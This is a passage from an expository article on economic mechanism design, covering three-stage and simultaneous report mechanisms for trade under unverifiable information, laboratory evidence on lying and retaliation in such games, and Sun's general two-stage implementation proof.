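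A large fine can also create the opposite false equilibrium. Suppose the fine is 10, both types of buyer always announce "high", and the seller would challenge any "low". A low-value buyer gets −4 from "high" and 5 − 10 = −5 from "low" followed by a challenge, so this buyer announces "high" and overpays. The seller is willing to challenge if they believe an unexpected "low" came from a high-value buyer, and sequential equilibrium allows this belief. This equilibrium exists at any fine of 9 or more, though at exactly 9 the low-value buyer is indifferent.

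With a fine between 8 and 9, the low-value buyer always prefers to report "low", and the only equilibrium is mixed. If the fine is 8.50 and the seller's signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a high-value buyer lies 4.2 per cent of the time, and lies less often as the seller's error rate falls. Eccles and Wegner distinguish *exact* implementation, in which correct signals always lead to the intended outcome, from *virtual* implementation, in which players may randomise but almost always reach that outcome. With a fine of 8.50, the trade achieves only virtual implementation.

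Whether players must move one at a time also matters. Eccles and Wegner note that earlier work by Sandeep Baliga, and by James Bergin and Arunava Sen, obtained much more permissive results by letting players move simultaneously. The mechanism of Chen and colleagues also uses simultaneous moves, so neither party can defer to the other's report. Sun shows that a two-stage design of this kind works for any rule when values are private and doubts are small.

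### Accepting less, or changing the contract

The general theorem shows only that at least one equilibrium has the wrong outcome, so a designer can still aim for a weaker goal: under every small perturbation, at least one equilibrium has an outcome close to the wanted one. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) mainly studies this goal. It also gives two conditions under which it is impossible to make every equilibrium outcome right. The weaker goal makes sense if the parties can coordinate on the good equilibrium, which is doubtful in the trade because the buyer prefers the equilibrium in which the price is always 10.

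Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used a three-stage mechanism to argue that contracts can overcome unverifiable information, which casts doubt on the idea that firms own assets partly to protect their investments. Aghion and colleagues conclude that this idea regains some force if such mechanisms are fragile. They support it with a model in which only the buyer observes the quality, which departs much further from complete information than a small doubt does.

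Suppose the seller's care makes the good more likely to be worth 14 to the buyer instead of 10, and the seller can get 10 for the good elsewhere. The contract lets the buyer purchase at 13.99. The buyer accepts if the good is worth 14, and otherwise the seller sells it elsewhere for 10. High quality therefore earns the seller an extra 3.99, almost the full difference of 4, and nobody has to report anything.

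Now suppose the seller cannot use the good elsewhere, so a good that the buyer does not get is wasted. If a low-value buyer gets it with probability q, a high-value buyer will pay at most 14(1 − q) extra to get it for certain. To give the seller an extra 4 for high quality, q must be at most 10/14, which wastes at least 4/14, or about 29 per cent, of the low-quality goods. The right to sell elsewhere removes this waste, but only because the good is worth as much to someone else as to a low-value buyer.

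How much small doubts matter in practice depends partly on whether real sellers believe a surprising report over their own signal. Aghion and colleagues had begun to test this in laboratory treatments that gave buyers and sellers noisy signals.

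## How people play the three-stage mechanism

The three-stage mechanism works only if buyer and seller trust each other to choose as the theory predicts. In one laboratory experiment, many buyers lied because they feared the seller would challenge an honest report. In another, buyers punished sellers for justified challenges, and sellers learned not to challenge lies.

### Buyers who do not trust the seller

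In the experiment by Aghion and colleagues, a good was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the intended price was half its value, 35 or 10. The buyer announced a value, and the seller could challenge it. After a challenge, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the good for 25 if the announcement was "low" or 75 if it was "high". If the buyer bought, the seller received both the price and the fine. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid a fine of 25. The payoffs for a good worth 70 were as follows.

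| How the game ends | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| "high", seller accepts | 35 | 35 |
| "high", seller challenges, buyer refuses to pay 75 | −25 | −25 |
| "low", seller accepts | 60 | 10 |
| "low", seller challenges, buyer buys at 25 | 20 | 50 |
| "low", seller challenges, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

In the main sessions, 348 students at the University of Melbourne each played ten rounds with perfect information about the value and ten with slightly unreliable information. They kept the same role, buyer or seller, throughout and met a new partner in each of the ten rounds.

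With perfect information, the last two stages went almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93 per cent of lies and fewer than 5 per cent of honest reports. Buyers who had lied bought at the price of 25 in more than 90 per cent of cases. Yet buyers announced "low" for a good worth 70 in 31 per cent of cases, and still in about 24 per cent in the last four rounds. In the last five rounds, 61 per cent of buyers never lied and 17 per cent lied every time.

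Given how often sellers challenged, these lies gave buyers an expected payoff of about 22.6, compared with about 32.5 for an honest report.

To find out why buyers lied, Aghion and colleagues ran longer sessions with another 90 students and paid buyers for accurate predictions of the sellers' behaviour. On average, buyers put the chance of a challenge at 30 per cent after an honest report of "high" and 59 per cent after a lie. The true rates were 9 and 85 per cent. Given the buyers' average beliefs, the expected payoff is about 17 from honesty and about 37 from lying.

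In 79 per cent of cases, buyers who lied expected to profit from it. In 73 per cent of cases, buyers who told the truth also expected that lying would have paid better, so many of them seem to have been honest at what they thought was their own expense. These figures may exaggerate the pessimism, because the true rates are close to 0 and 100 per cent, so nearly any error from a careless answer would be towards the middle.

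Experience did little to correct the beliefs. A buyer who always lies never sees how sellers respond to an honest report. In the longer sessions, 27 per cent of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds, and these buyers told two thirds of the lies in those rounds.

A further treatment tested whether fear caused the lies. It barred sellers from challenging a report of "high", as does the contract for the trade at 14 or 10. In the second half of these sessions, buyers with perfect information lied only 7 per cent of the time. A designer can use this remedy when only one party has something to reveal, but generally not when both do.

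### Adding small doubts

In the rounds with unreliable information, the buyer and seller each saw a coloured ball drawn from a container of twenty, in which one or two balls had the wrong colour. The two signals were therefore equally reliable, and each was wrong 5 or 10 per cent of the time. If the signals differed, the good was worth 45 on average.

| | Perfect information | 5% wrong signals | 10% wrong signals |
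|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who announce "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenge "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenge "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers with a low signal who buy after "low" and a challenge | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

Buyers lied more because their beliefs changed. The share who thought a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42 to 25 per cent, and more buyers feared a challenge to an honest report. The theory of small doubts shows that the truthful equilibrium can also break down if sellers with a high signal defer to a buyer who announces "low", but sellers rarely did this, and it did not make lying attractive.

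When signals were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, buyers lied about as often as they did at 5 per cent. Removing the seller's right to challenge "high" helped less than it had with perfect information, and buyers still lied 27 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of signals were wrong.

Standard theory explains this pattern only in part. If the players care only about money, buyers never lie in the mixed equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues derive. Instead, sellers with a low signal challenge honest reports 28.5 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of signals are wrong, and 62.5 per cent of the time when 10 per cent are wrong. The observed rates were 21 and 19 per cent respectively. Buyers do lie in equilibrium if they are also willing to give up some money to punish a seller who challenges them.

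### Buyers who punish a justified challenge

*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) studies that willingness to punish. In the experiment, the seller first chose how much effort to make. Low effort cost 30 and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer, while high effort cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. The buyer then announced a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20. The price was 70 for an announcement of 100 and rose by 15 with each step. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could buy the good for 5 more than the announced value. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 250.

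In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the seller chooses high effort, the buyer announces 260, and each earns 70. Without the right to challenge, the buyer would always announce 100, so the seller would choose low effort and together they would earn 90 instead of 140.

Most buyers told small lies. A buyer who announces 240 for a good worth 260 pays 175 instead of 190. If the seller challenges, the buyer earns 15 more by buying at 245 than by refusing. But refusing lowers the seller's payoff by 745, because the seller pays 250 instead of receiving 495.

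After high effort, buyers told small lies (announcements of 200 to 240) in 54 per cent of cases. Sellers challenged only 26 per cent of these lies, and buyers refused the offer after 94 per cent of those challenges. Before learning how the seller would respond, 82 per cent of buyers thought a challenge to 240 unlikely or impossible. Of the sellers who faced a small lie after high effort, 72 per cent expected the buyer to refuse the offer if challenged.

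Sellers made high effort only 57 per cent of the time. When the parties could opt out of the mechanism in later rounds, buyers did so 58 per cent of the time and sellers 16 per cent.

Fehr and colleagues explain this with a model in which people care about revenge. Each person maximises their own money minus ψλ times the other person's money. The number λ measures grievance. It is 0 if a person expects at least the payoff that the pricing rule promises them, and 1 if they expect the worst the other person could inflict. The number ψ is the most that a fully aggrieved person would pay to take 1 from the other. A buyer who has just paid the fine is fully aggrieved, even though the buyer's own lie led to the challenge.

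Such a buyer refuses to buy if ψ exceeds 15/745, or about 0.02. If the seller is certain of a refusal, challenging costs the seller 425 (the lost price of 175 plus the fine of 250) and the buyer 335, so the seller challenges only if the seller's own ψ exceeds 425/335, or about 1.27. Estimates from these experiments put buyers' ψ between 0.17 and 0.46. At those values, buyers retaliate by refusing to buy, and sellers with a similar ψ who expect a refusal don't challenge.

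The difference arises from the order of moves. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) point out in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, an earlier version of the article, that the buyer has already lost the fine when deciding whether to retaliate, while the seller can still avoid a fine by staying silent.

Two weeks before the experiment, participants answered questions about how they respond to unkind treatment, and their answers support this explanation. Buyers who scored above the median for vengefulness were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort, after controlling for their beliefs about challenges. When effort was low, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

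### Attempts to repair the mechanism

Fehr and colleagues tried several changes. The table covers goods produced with high effort, apart from the first and last columns of figures.

| Treatment | High effort | Small lies | Small lies challenged | Offers refused after those challenges | Buyers who opt out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, fine of 250 | 57% | 54% | 26% | 94% | 58% |
| Every price lower by 20 | 75% | 15% | 67% | 80% | 65% |
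| Prices lower by 20, fine of 80 | 79% | 10% | 100% | 56% | 64% |
| Main, with intensive training | 78% | 19% | 72% | 55% | 57% |

Lower prices raise the buyer's payoff whenever the seller does not challenge. This favours honesty, since sellers challenge honest reports less often than lies. Small lies became rare, but 38 per cent of buyers announced more than 260 after high effort. The lower prices gave an honest buyer 90 and the seller 50, and buyers may have feared that sellers would resent this. Only 39 per cent of buyers were sure that no seller would challenge an honest report, compared with 66 per cent in the main treatment.

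The exaggerated announcements passed the gains to the sellers. In the later rounds, pairs that kept the mechanism earned about 109 together, compared with 95 for pairs that dropped it. But the buyers in pairs that kept it earned only 71, compared with about 76 without it, so buyers had a financial reason to opt out.

Fehr and colleagues also ran sessions with the same prices in which the seller could not challenge a truthful announcement. No real contract could include this rule, because its enforcer would have to know the truth, but it isolates the effect of buyers' fear of being challenged after an honest announcement. Exaggerated announcements almost disappeared. But buyers still refused 87 per cent of offers after small lies, and pairs still dropped the mechanism 58 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent without the rule.

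In the intensive training, participants learned about the other party's incentives and practised for six rounds against a computer that played the equilibrium strategy. They then lied less and challenged more, but the average pair earned only 54.5, well below the 90 available without any mechanism. Fehr and colleagues conclude that training did not reduce retaliation. But in their data, refusals after small lies and high effort fell from 94 per cent to 55 per cent (23 of 42 cases), which suggests that training helped somewhat. Some refusals in the main treatment may therefore have come from misunderstanding, or from resentment that better understanding reduced.

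### Whether mistakes could explain the results

Erlei and Roß (2014), in *Bounded Rationality as an Essential Ingredient of the Holdup Problem*, blame mistakes instead of revenge. In their experiment at Clausthal University of Technology, a seller could spend 30 to raise the good's value to the buyer from 50 to 100, and the buyer could spend 15 to cut the seller's cost from 30 to 10. The buyer then reported the value, the seller reported the cost, and each could challenge the other. The challenged party paid the challenger 60, and a failed challenge cost the challenger 120.

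Only 17 of 200 trades followed the equilibrium, and about a third of all reports were false. Buyer and seller together earned an average of 186 per round. They would have earned 220 if neither had invested or challenged. Pairs in another treatment, where one party bought the other's firm, earned 231.

Erlei and Roß fit these choices with a *logit agent quantal response equilibrium*. In this model, people choose better options more often, but not always, and they take into account that everyone, including themselves, may make mistakes later. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(expected payoff/μ), where μ measures how error-prone people are. The best-fitting μ was 39, so an option worth 39 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

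The model fits the buyers' final choices well. After a challenge, a buyer with a value of 100 could gain 40 by buying at 60. The model predicts that 74 per cent would buy, and 76 per cent did. It also predicts that 44 per cent of buyers with a value of 50 would buy at a loss of 10, and 41 per cent did. In the model, mistakes in the last stage weaken the incentives in every earlier stage, which accounts for people doing worse with the mechanism than without it.

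Mistakes of this kind cannot lead people to choose the worse of two options more often than the better one. It is therefore hard to explain even the results of Erlei and Roß with such mistakes, since their sellers sold at a loss of 10 in 68 per cent of cases, where the model predicts 44 per cent. The 94 per cent of refusals in the main treatment of Fehr and colleagues are much harder to explain this way. Mistakes should also lead buyers to accept offers that they ought to refuse. In the two treatments with lower prices, buyers who had told the truth or exaggerated faced 29 such offers and accepted one. They almost always avoided losses as small as 5, yet buyers who had told small lies gave up 15 or more in most cases.

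### What happens when the fine changes

Mistakes, fear of other people's mistakes, and retaliation lead to different predictions about the effect of the fine. The two treatments with lower prices are a fair test of these predictions because they differ only in whether the fine is 250 or 80.

If buyers refuse by mistake, the fine should not affect how often they do so, since they have already paid it when they choose. Sellers should challenge more when the fine is large, as long as they expect fewer than half of buyers to refuse. Instead, after high effort, sellers challenged less often with the larger fine (20 of 30 small lies with a fine of 250, and all 16 with a fine of 80), and buyers refused more often (16 of 20 times with the larger fine, and 9 of 16 with the smaller).

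A buyer who fears false challenges should choose the safest report, which depends on the fine. With a fine of 250, any challenge causes a large loss, so the buyer exaggerates the value to avoid one. With a fine of 80, the buyer can announce 100, expect a challenge, buy at 105 and keep 260 − 105 − 80 = 75 for certain. An honest report yields 90 without a challenge and −80 with one, so it is better on average only if the chance of a challenge is below 9 per cent.

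Buyers behaved as this account predicts. When the fine fell from 250 to 80, the share of announcements above 260 fell from 38 to 16 per cent, and the share of announcements of 100 rose from 1 to 41 per cent. Buyers who had turned down a 50-50 bet to win $12 or lose $10 made 64 of the 65 announcements of 100, but only 34 of the 46 honest ones.

Retaliation can explain why buyers refuse a profitable offer, but fear cannot, because nobody moves after the buyer. Retaliation should be more common when it costs less. The table compares what a refusal costs each party after different lies about a high-value good.

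| Lie and fine | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Buyer's cost per 1 taken from the seller | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 instead of 70, fine of 25 (Aghion and colleagues) | 45 | 75 | 0.60 | under 10% |
| 100 instead of 260, fine of 80 (Fehr and colleagues) | 155 | 265 | 0.58 | about 4% |
| 200 to 240 instead of 260, fine of 80 (Fehr and colleagues) | 15 to 55 | 365 to 405 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 56% |
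| 200 to 240 instead of 260, fine of 250 (Fehr and colleagues) | 15 to 55 | 705 to 745 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 80 to 94% |

Refusals become common once the buyer's cost ratio falls below the range of 0.17 to 0.46 that people seem willing to pay. This also explains why the two experiments differ, since Aghion and colleagues chose their numbers to make revenge expensive. The contract for the trade at 14 or 10 risks refusals because its ratio is 1/24, or about 0.04, which is below that range.

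The effect of the fine alone is less certain than it appears from the table. Across both effort levels, buyers who told small lies refused 79 per cent of offers with the fine of 250 and 64 per cent with the fine of 80, a difference that is not statistically significant. Buyers also chose which lies to tell, and those who announced 100 probably planned to buy from the start. Still, of the three explanations, only retaliation accounts for refusal rates far above one half. Fear best explains why buyers avoid honest reports that sellers would have accepted, and mistakes probably add to both problems.

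### The retaliatory-seller mechanism

A designer could try to remove the opportunity for revenge by making each party's payoff independent of the other's report. Fehr and colleagues prove that, if all payments stay between the two parties, only fixed-price contracts meet this condition. If only the buyer's value can vary, the contract may give the buyer an option to buy at that price. If the seller's cost can vary too, even the decision to trade cannot depend on either the value or the cost. When the good always changes hands, such contracts cannot set different prices for high and low quality.

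Fehr and colleagues therefore use the desire for revenge instead of trying to remove it. In their *retaliatory-seller mechanism*, buyer and seller report the value at the same time. If the reports agree, they trade at the corresponding price. If the reports differ, the seller pays a fine and then either accepts the buyer's price or challenges. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine and chooses whether to buy, as before.

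When a buyer lies, an honest seller has now already lost money because of the lie and paid the fine that used to make challenging risky. With the prices and fines of the main treatment, a seller who is sure of a refusal challenges if ψ exceeds 0.52, compared with 1.27 before. Refusing also harms the seller less, so the buyer's threshold rises, but only from 0.02 to 0.03.

In the first ten rounds, the reports differed in 184 of 400 trades. In 131 of these, the buyer had not reported too low a value. Sellers still challenged in 69 of the 131 cases, and buyers then refused to buy in 63 of the 69. The new rules did work when buyers reported too low a value. Sellers challenged in 50 of these 53 cases, and buyers then bought in 37 of the 50. In the second phase, sellers made high effort in 366 of 400 trades, and nearly all the reports that followed were truthful.

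The simultaneous report mechanism has a truthful equilibrium whenever the three-stage mechanism with the same fines has one, and in some cases where the three-stage mechanism has none. But it can also have false equilibria that the three-stage mechanism lacks. Fehr and colleagues construct an example with strongly vengeful sellers in which both parties report 240 for a good worth 260. A seller who expects the buyer to report 240 would rather report 240 too and receive 175 than pay a fine and start a dispute.

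## Building the simultaneous report mechanism

The retaliatory-seller mechanism begins with simultaneous reports, but the seller still has to decide whether to challenge a buyer whose report differs. The simultaneous report mechanism removes this decision. If the two reports differ, the buyer goes straight to the test pair, and nobody else moves. The seller now agrees or challenges through the report itself, without knowing what the buyer is reporting.

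Chen and colleagues published the mechanism in 2023 as a class of two-stage designs that can implement any choice rule. Sun, one of the five coauthors, had presented an early version with complete rules and a proof in a chapter of a 2015 thesis.

### The rules for the trade

Under the general rule in Sun's thesis, and with a fine of 20, the trade at 14 or 10 works like this:

1. Buyer and seller each report "high" or "low" at the same time. If both report "high", the buyer gets the good for 14. If both report "low", the buyer gets it for 10.
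2. If the reports differ, the buyer pays a fine of 20 to a third party and then chooses between buying at 6 and the free half chance.
3. Buying counts as "high" and the half chance counts as "low". If the seller's report matches the buyer's choice, the seller receives 20 from the third party. If not, the seller pays the third party 20. The seller also keeps the price of 6 if the buyer buys.

| Reports (buyer, seller) | Payoffs in the high state (buyer, seller) | Payoffs in the low state (buyer, seller) |
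|---|---|---|
| high, high | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| high, low | −12, −14 | −15, 20 |
| low, high | −12, 26 | −15, −20 |
| low, low | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |

When the reports differ, the payoffs depend on the buyer's last choice. In the high state, buying gives the buyer 14 − 6 − 20 = −12 and the half chance gives 7 − 20 = −13, so the buyer buys. In the low state, buying gives −16 and the half chance gives −15, so the buyer takes the half chance.

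Telling the truth is then a *dominant* strategy for the seller, meaning it is best whatever the buyer reports. In the high state, reporting "high" gives the seller 14 instead of −14 if the buyer is honest, and 26 instead of 10 if the buyer lies. In the low state, reporting "low" gives the seller 10 instead of −20 if the buyer is honest, and 20 instead of 14 if the buyer exaggerates. A buyer who expects the seller to be truthful gets 0 by telling the truth, and loses 12 in the high state or 15 in the low state by lying. Both therefore report the truth, the price is correct and nobody pays a fine.

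In the three-stage mechanism, a seller who sees a false "low" has to guess how a buyer who has just behaved strangely will act next. In the simultaneous report mechanism, the seller reports without seeing the buyer's report, so the seller cannot treat it as evidence about the good and only has to expect that the buyer will pick the better of two options if the reports differ. Sun describes merging the two moves as a way to stop the information leakage from buyer to seller that made the three-stage mechanism fragile.

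The mechanism still needs its second stage because, as in the three-stage mechanism, the wrong price is a Nash equilibrium outcome in the high state. In that equilibrium, both report "low" and the buyer plans to take the half chance if the reports differ, so a seller who switched to "high" would get −20 instead of 10. Subgame perfection again rules out the buyer's plan because it is an empty threat.

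Two applications use slightly different rules, under which both parties pay a fine as soon as their reports differ, before the second stage starts. The parties are computers that keep a shared ledger in *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus* (2022) and people who claim the same item in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (2022). In the trade, a designer could use these rules by charging the buyer and seller 20 each and then paying the seller 40 for a report that matches the buyer's choice. The payoffs would be identical to those in the table.

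### Why the fine must exceed 14

Let F be the fine. For truth to be the seller's dominant strategy and the buyer's best reply, F has to satisfy three inequalities:

- The seller must gain by contradicting a false "low". This requires 6 + F > 10, so F must exceed 4.
- A high-value buyer must lose by lying to a truthful seller. This requires 14 − 6 − F < 0, so F must exceed 8.
- The seller must gain by contradicting a false "high". The seller gets F by contradicting it and 14 by agreeing, so F must exceed 14.

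The last inequality is new. In the three-stage mechanism for the trade, an announcement of "high" ends the game, so the seller has no decision to make. In the simultaneous version, a seller who expects an exaggerated report can match it and sell a good worth 10 for 14.

A low-value buyer who expects the seller to report "high" may also report "high", and overpay, to avoid the fine. With a fine of 12, the buyer loses 4 by reporting "high" and 7 by reporting "low" and paying the fine for a half chance of getting the good. If the buyer reports "high", the seller gets 14 by reporting "high" and 12 by reporting "low". Both reporting "high" is therefore an equilibrium in the low state, and the seller prefers it to the truthful one.

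Sun introduces the mechanism with a fine of 9 and the same test pair, works through only the high state in detail, and says that the parties will similarly both report "low" in the low state. But with this fine, both reporting "high" is a second equilibrium in the low state. If the seller reports "high", the buyer loses 4 with either report, by overpaying after reporting "high" or by paying 9 for a half chance worth 5 after reporting "low". The seller prefers 14 to anything a mismatch would bring. For the buyer, reporting "high" is never better than reporting "low" and is worse if the seller is truthful, so a cautious buyer would avoid it. However, implementation requires the wanted outcome to be the only equilibrium outcome, and at any fine above 9 and below 14 the buyer strictly prefers to match the seller's false report.

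The seller's payments in that example also differ from those in Sun's general mechanism. Under the example's list of rules, the seller receives 9 whenever the buyer buys and pays 9 whenever the buyer refuses. In the high state, the seller could then report "low" against an honest buyer and, when the buyer buys at 6, collect 15 instead of 14. Sun's diagram of the game shows the seller losing 9 in this case, which fits the general rule better. Rewarding the seller whenever the buyer buys works in the three-stage mechanism, because a challenge always means that the seller thinks the value is high. With simultaneous reports, the seller can also report "low", so the reward has to depend on whether the seller's report was right.

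A fine between 8 and 9 also works, for a different reason. A low-value buyer who expects the seller to report "high" would then lose less by disagreeing than by agreeing and overpaying. Reporting truthfully is therefore the buyer's dominant strategy in the low state, and the seller's best response is to do the same. But a high-value buyer would lose less than 1 by lying. A fine above 14 gives everyone a stronger reason to be truthful.

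The minimum fine depends on how much a party can gain by agreeing to a lie. In an ownership dispute, the rightful owner gains nothing by agreeing that the item belongs to someone else. *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* shows that an arbitrarily small fine is therefore enough to make truthful reports the only subgame perfect outcome. Sun mentions Cheng-Zhong Qin and Chun-Lei Yang's earlier two-stage mechanism for such disputes, which ends in an auction.

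### More than two values

If the good could also be worth 12, the designer can replace the test pair with a menu of lotteries, one for each value. One such menu is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which draws a random price between 0 and 20 and sells the good at that price if the buyer's stated value is higher.

Suppose the price should equal the true value, and the fine is again 20. Buyer and seller each report 10, 12 or 14. If their reports differ, the buyer pays the fine and states a second value, which is used in the procedure. The seller receives the price of any sale, and gains 20 if this second value matches the seller's report or loses 20 otherwise.

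Suppose the good is worth 12 and the buyer reports 10. After a mismatch, the buyer would state 12 to maximise their gain from the procedure. The procedure is worth 3.60 to the buyer and brings the seller 3.60 on average, so the seller's options are as follows.

| Seller's report | What happens | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | sale at 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 12 | mismatch, and the buyer states 12 | 23.60 | −16.40 |
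| 14 | mismatch, and the buyer states 12 | −16.40 | −16.40 |

The seller earns the reward only by reporting the exact value, whereas in the three-stage mechanism a seller can win a challenge by naming the wrong value. With a full menu, the seller has one best report for each state, regardless of what the buyer reports.

When there are many possible values, the menu penalizes the seller as much for a small mismatch as for a large one. If the buyer states 12.10, a seller who reported 12 loses as much as one who reported 20. The designer can reduce this risk by listing fewer values, but a buyer whose true value lies between two of them may choose either.

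### The general mechanism

In the trade, only the buyer has something to reveal. In 1992, John Moore proposed simpler games in which every player moves just once. According to Sun, those games apply naturally only when just one of two parties has preferences that vary with the state, or when both parties' preferences are perfectly correlated. Sun's mechanism works for any number of agents, all of whom may have something to reveal.

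Number the agents from 1 to n. Each one reports two types, their own and that of the agent just before them, and agent 1 reports on agent n. Let R be the most that any change of outcome could be worth in money to any agent, and choose an amount D greater than R. The rules are as follows:

1. All agents report at the same time. There are now two reports about each agent, one from that agent and one from the next. If each such pair agrees, the outcome is the one the choice rule assigns to the reported types.
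2. If some pairs disagree, the agent with the lowest number among those whose type is in dispute, agent i, pays (n + 1 − i)D. This agent then chooses from a menu with one lottery for each of their possible types, and the chosen lottery is the outcome.
3. The agent who reported on agent i receives (n + 1 − i)D if that report names the type whose lottery agent i chose, and otherwise pays the same amount.

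The menus come from the Abreu–Matsushima lemma, so each type strictly prefers its own lottery. With three agents, Ann, Bob and Carl, and D = 20, the payments are as follows.

| First disagreement | Who pays and chooses a lottery | Amount | Who gains or loses the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's type | Ann | 60 | Bob |
| Bob's type | Bob | 40 | Carl |
| Carl's type | Carl | 20 | Ann |

The designer settles only one disagreement. If Ann and Bob disagree about Ann, it does not matter what anyone said about Bob or Carl. So only one agent moves in the second stage, and that agent does not have to predict what anyone else will do. The game has two stages regardless of the number of agents, whereas Sun counts three stages per agent in Moore and Repullo's version.

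With two agents, the mechanism covers a trade in which outsiders know neither the buyer's value nor the seller's cost. Suppose the cost is either 3 or 5. The buyer and seller each report a value and a cost. If their reported values differ, the buyer pays 2D and chooses from a menu. If only their reported costs differ, the seller pays D and chooses, for example, between supplying a unit for 4 and not trading.

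### Why everyone reports the truth

The proof goes through the agents in order. At each step it discards reports that are strictly worse than the truth, given what earlier steps have established.

1. *Any agent who chooses a lottery chooses truthfully.* The payment does not depend on which lottery the agent chooses, and the agent's own type's lottery is strictly the best on the menu.

2. *Bob reports Ann's type truthfully.* Suppose first that Ann has told the truth about herself. If Bob misreports her type, she has to choose a lottery, she chooses the true one, and Bob pays nD. If he reports it truthfully, the worst that can happen is a disagreement about his own type, which costs him (n − 1)D. He saves at least D by telling the truth, and D is more than any difference between the outcomes could be worth to him.

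Now suppose Ann has lied. If Bob reports her true type, she has to choose between lotteries. She chooses the one for her true type, and Bob receives nD. If he repeats her lie, he receives nothing, and if he names another false type, he pays nD. Bob should therefore report the truth whatever Ann says.

3. *Ann reports her own type truthfully.* She expects Bob to tell the truth about her, so a lie costs her nD. If she tells the truth, the worst that can happen is that her report on the last agent proves wrong, which costs her D. She saves at least (n − 1)D, which is again more than any outcome could be worth.

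4. *Carl reports Bob's type truthfully.* The reports about Ann now agree, so any dispute about Bob will come next. Carl's position is the same as Bob's in step 2, with smaller amounts. If Bob is honest, misreporting him costs Carl (n − 1)D, while the truth costs Carl at most (n − 2)D. If Bob has lied, exposing him earns Carl (n − 1)D.

5. *Bob reports his own type truthfully.* A lie would cost him (n − 1)D. If he tells the truth, no dispute can involve him any more, because the reports about him and about Ann both agree.

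The same argument applies to each remaining agent in turn. At the last step, Ann would pay D for misreporting the last agent and nothing for telling the truth, and the last agent would pay D for lying. All reports are then true, and the mechanism selects the outcome that the choice rule assigns to the true state.

At every step, the discarded report is strictly worse than the truth, so the proof also excludes equilibria in which agents choose their reports at random. Many constructions for one-round mechanisms do not exclude these equilibria. The proof does not use monotonicity, an integer game or an outcome that is bad for everybody, and the designer does not need to know how likely any state is.

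A group of n agents needs 2n + 1 steps of reasoning, starting with the choice from the menu. This is five steps for a buyer and seller who both have something to reveal, and 21 for ten people. In the trade with one possible seller type, three steps are enough. The buyer chooses well, so the seller is truthful, so the buyer is truthful.

### Why the fines must shrink

If all fines were equal, an agent might start an early dispute to escape a later one. Suppose each fine is 20 and Bob is deciding whether to report Ann's type truthfully. He has two possible types and thinks Carl is equally likely to name either of them. The agreed outcome and the lottery Bob would choose from his own menu are both worth 0 to him, but the lottery Ann would choose from her menu is worth 15 to him.

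If Bob tells the truth about Ann, his report about himself has a 50 per cent chance of differing from Carl's, whichever type he names, and his average payoff is −10. If he misreports Ann, he pays 20 for being wrong but gets the lottery worth 15, so his payoff is −5. Bob therefore does better by lying, although he is sure that Ann is honest and that the lie will fail. The proof up to this step does not rule out his belief about Carl, because the argument that Carl is truthful depends on Bob and Ann being truthful first.

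With fines of 60, 40 and 20, Bob gets −20 on average if he tells the truth about Ann and 15 − 60 = −45 if he lies. The fine for a dispute about Ann now exceeds the fine for a dispute about Bob by more than any lottery could be worth to him, so he can no longer gain by choosing which dispute to be in.

Each fine must therefore exceed the next by more than R, and the last must exceed R, so the first fine grows with the number of agents. In a group of ten, a dispute about agent 1 costs that agent 10D, even if the decision is no more important than one made by two people. The designer can choose the order, so it makes sense to put people who can afford large fines first. The second agent must also be able to afford the largest fine, because that fine applies to a wrong report about the first agent.

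### The conditions

Sun assumes that each agent has a finite number of types. This guarantees that a menu with one lottery per type exists, and that an agent who chooses the wrong lottery loses at least some fixed amount. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, by contrast, a buyer can have any value between 0 and 20. The buyer strictly prefers to state it exactly, but the loss from a misstatement shrinks towards zero as the stated value approaches the true one.

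The utility of the outcomes must lie within known limits, as in Moore and Repullo's version, because D has to exceed R.

The mechanism also needs transferable utility, so that the fine leaves the buyer's ranking of the menu unchanged. If paying 20 made the buyer so poor that buying at 6 became unattractive, a high-value buyer would take the half chance, and the seller would lose 20 despite reporting truthfully. The agents must have enough cash to make the payments. The buyer in the trade needs 26 in cash (20 for the fine and 6 for the price), nearly twice the highest price in the contract.

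The menus rely on expected utility and on the two conditions of the Abreu–Matsushima lemma: no two types of the same agent rank all lotteries the same way, and no type is indifferent between all outcomes.

Values must be private because the buyer makes the last choice after learning that the seller's report differed from the buyer's own. If the seller knew something about the quality that mattered to the buyer, learning of the difference could change the buyer's mind about the good, and the choice would no longer show what the buyer originally thought.

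Finally, Sun assumes complete information, but the proof uses much less. As in Moore and Repullo's version for three or more people, only the agent who reports on Ann has to know her type, and the same goes for the others. But Ann must be confident that Bob knows her type and will report it, and Carl must be confident that Ann and Bob will report the same type for her.

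## Checking what the simultaneous report mechanism assumes about the players

In both the three-stage and the simultaneous report mechanism, the seller tells the truth only if they trust the buyer to choose sensibly from the test pair. In the three-stage mechanism, the seller must still trust the buyer after hearing the buyer lie, whereas the simultaneous report mechanism requires this trust only before anyone has moved.

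### Beliefs before and after a surprise

Backward induction requires players to believe that the others are rational even after a surprising move, while initial rationalizability requires this only at the start of the game. Elchanan Ben-Porath studied the idea in 1997, and Eddie Dekel and Marciano Siniscalchi later introduced the concept that Sun uses.

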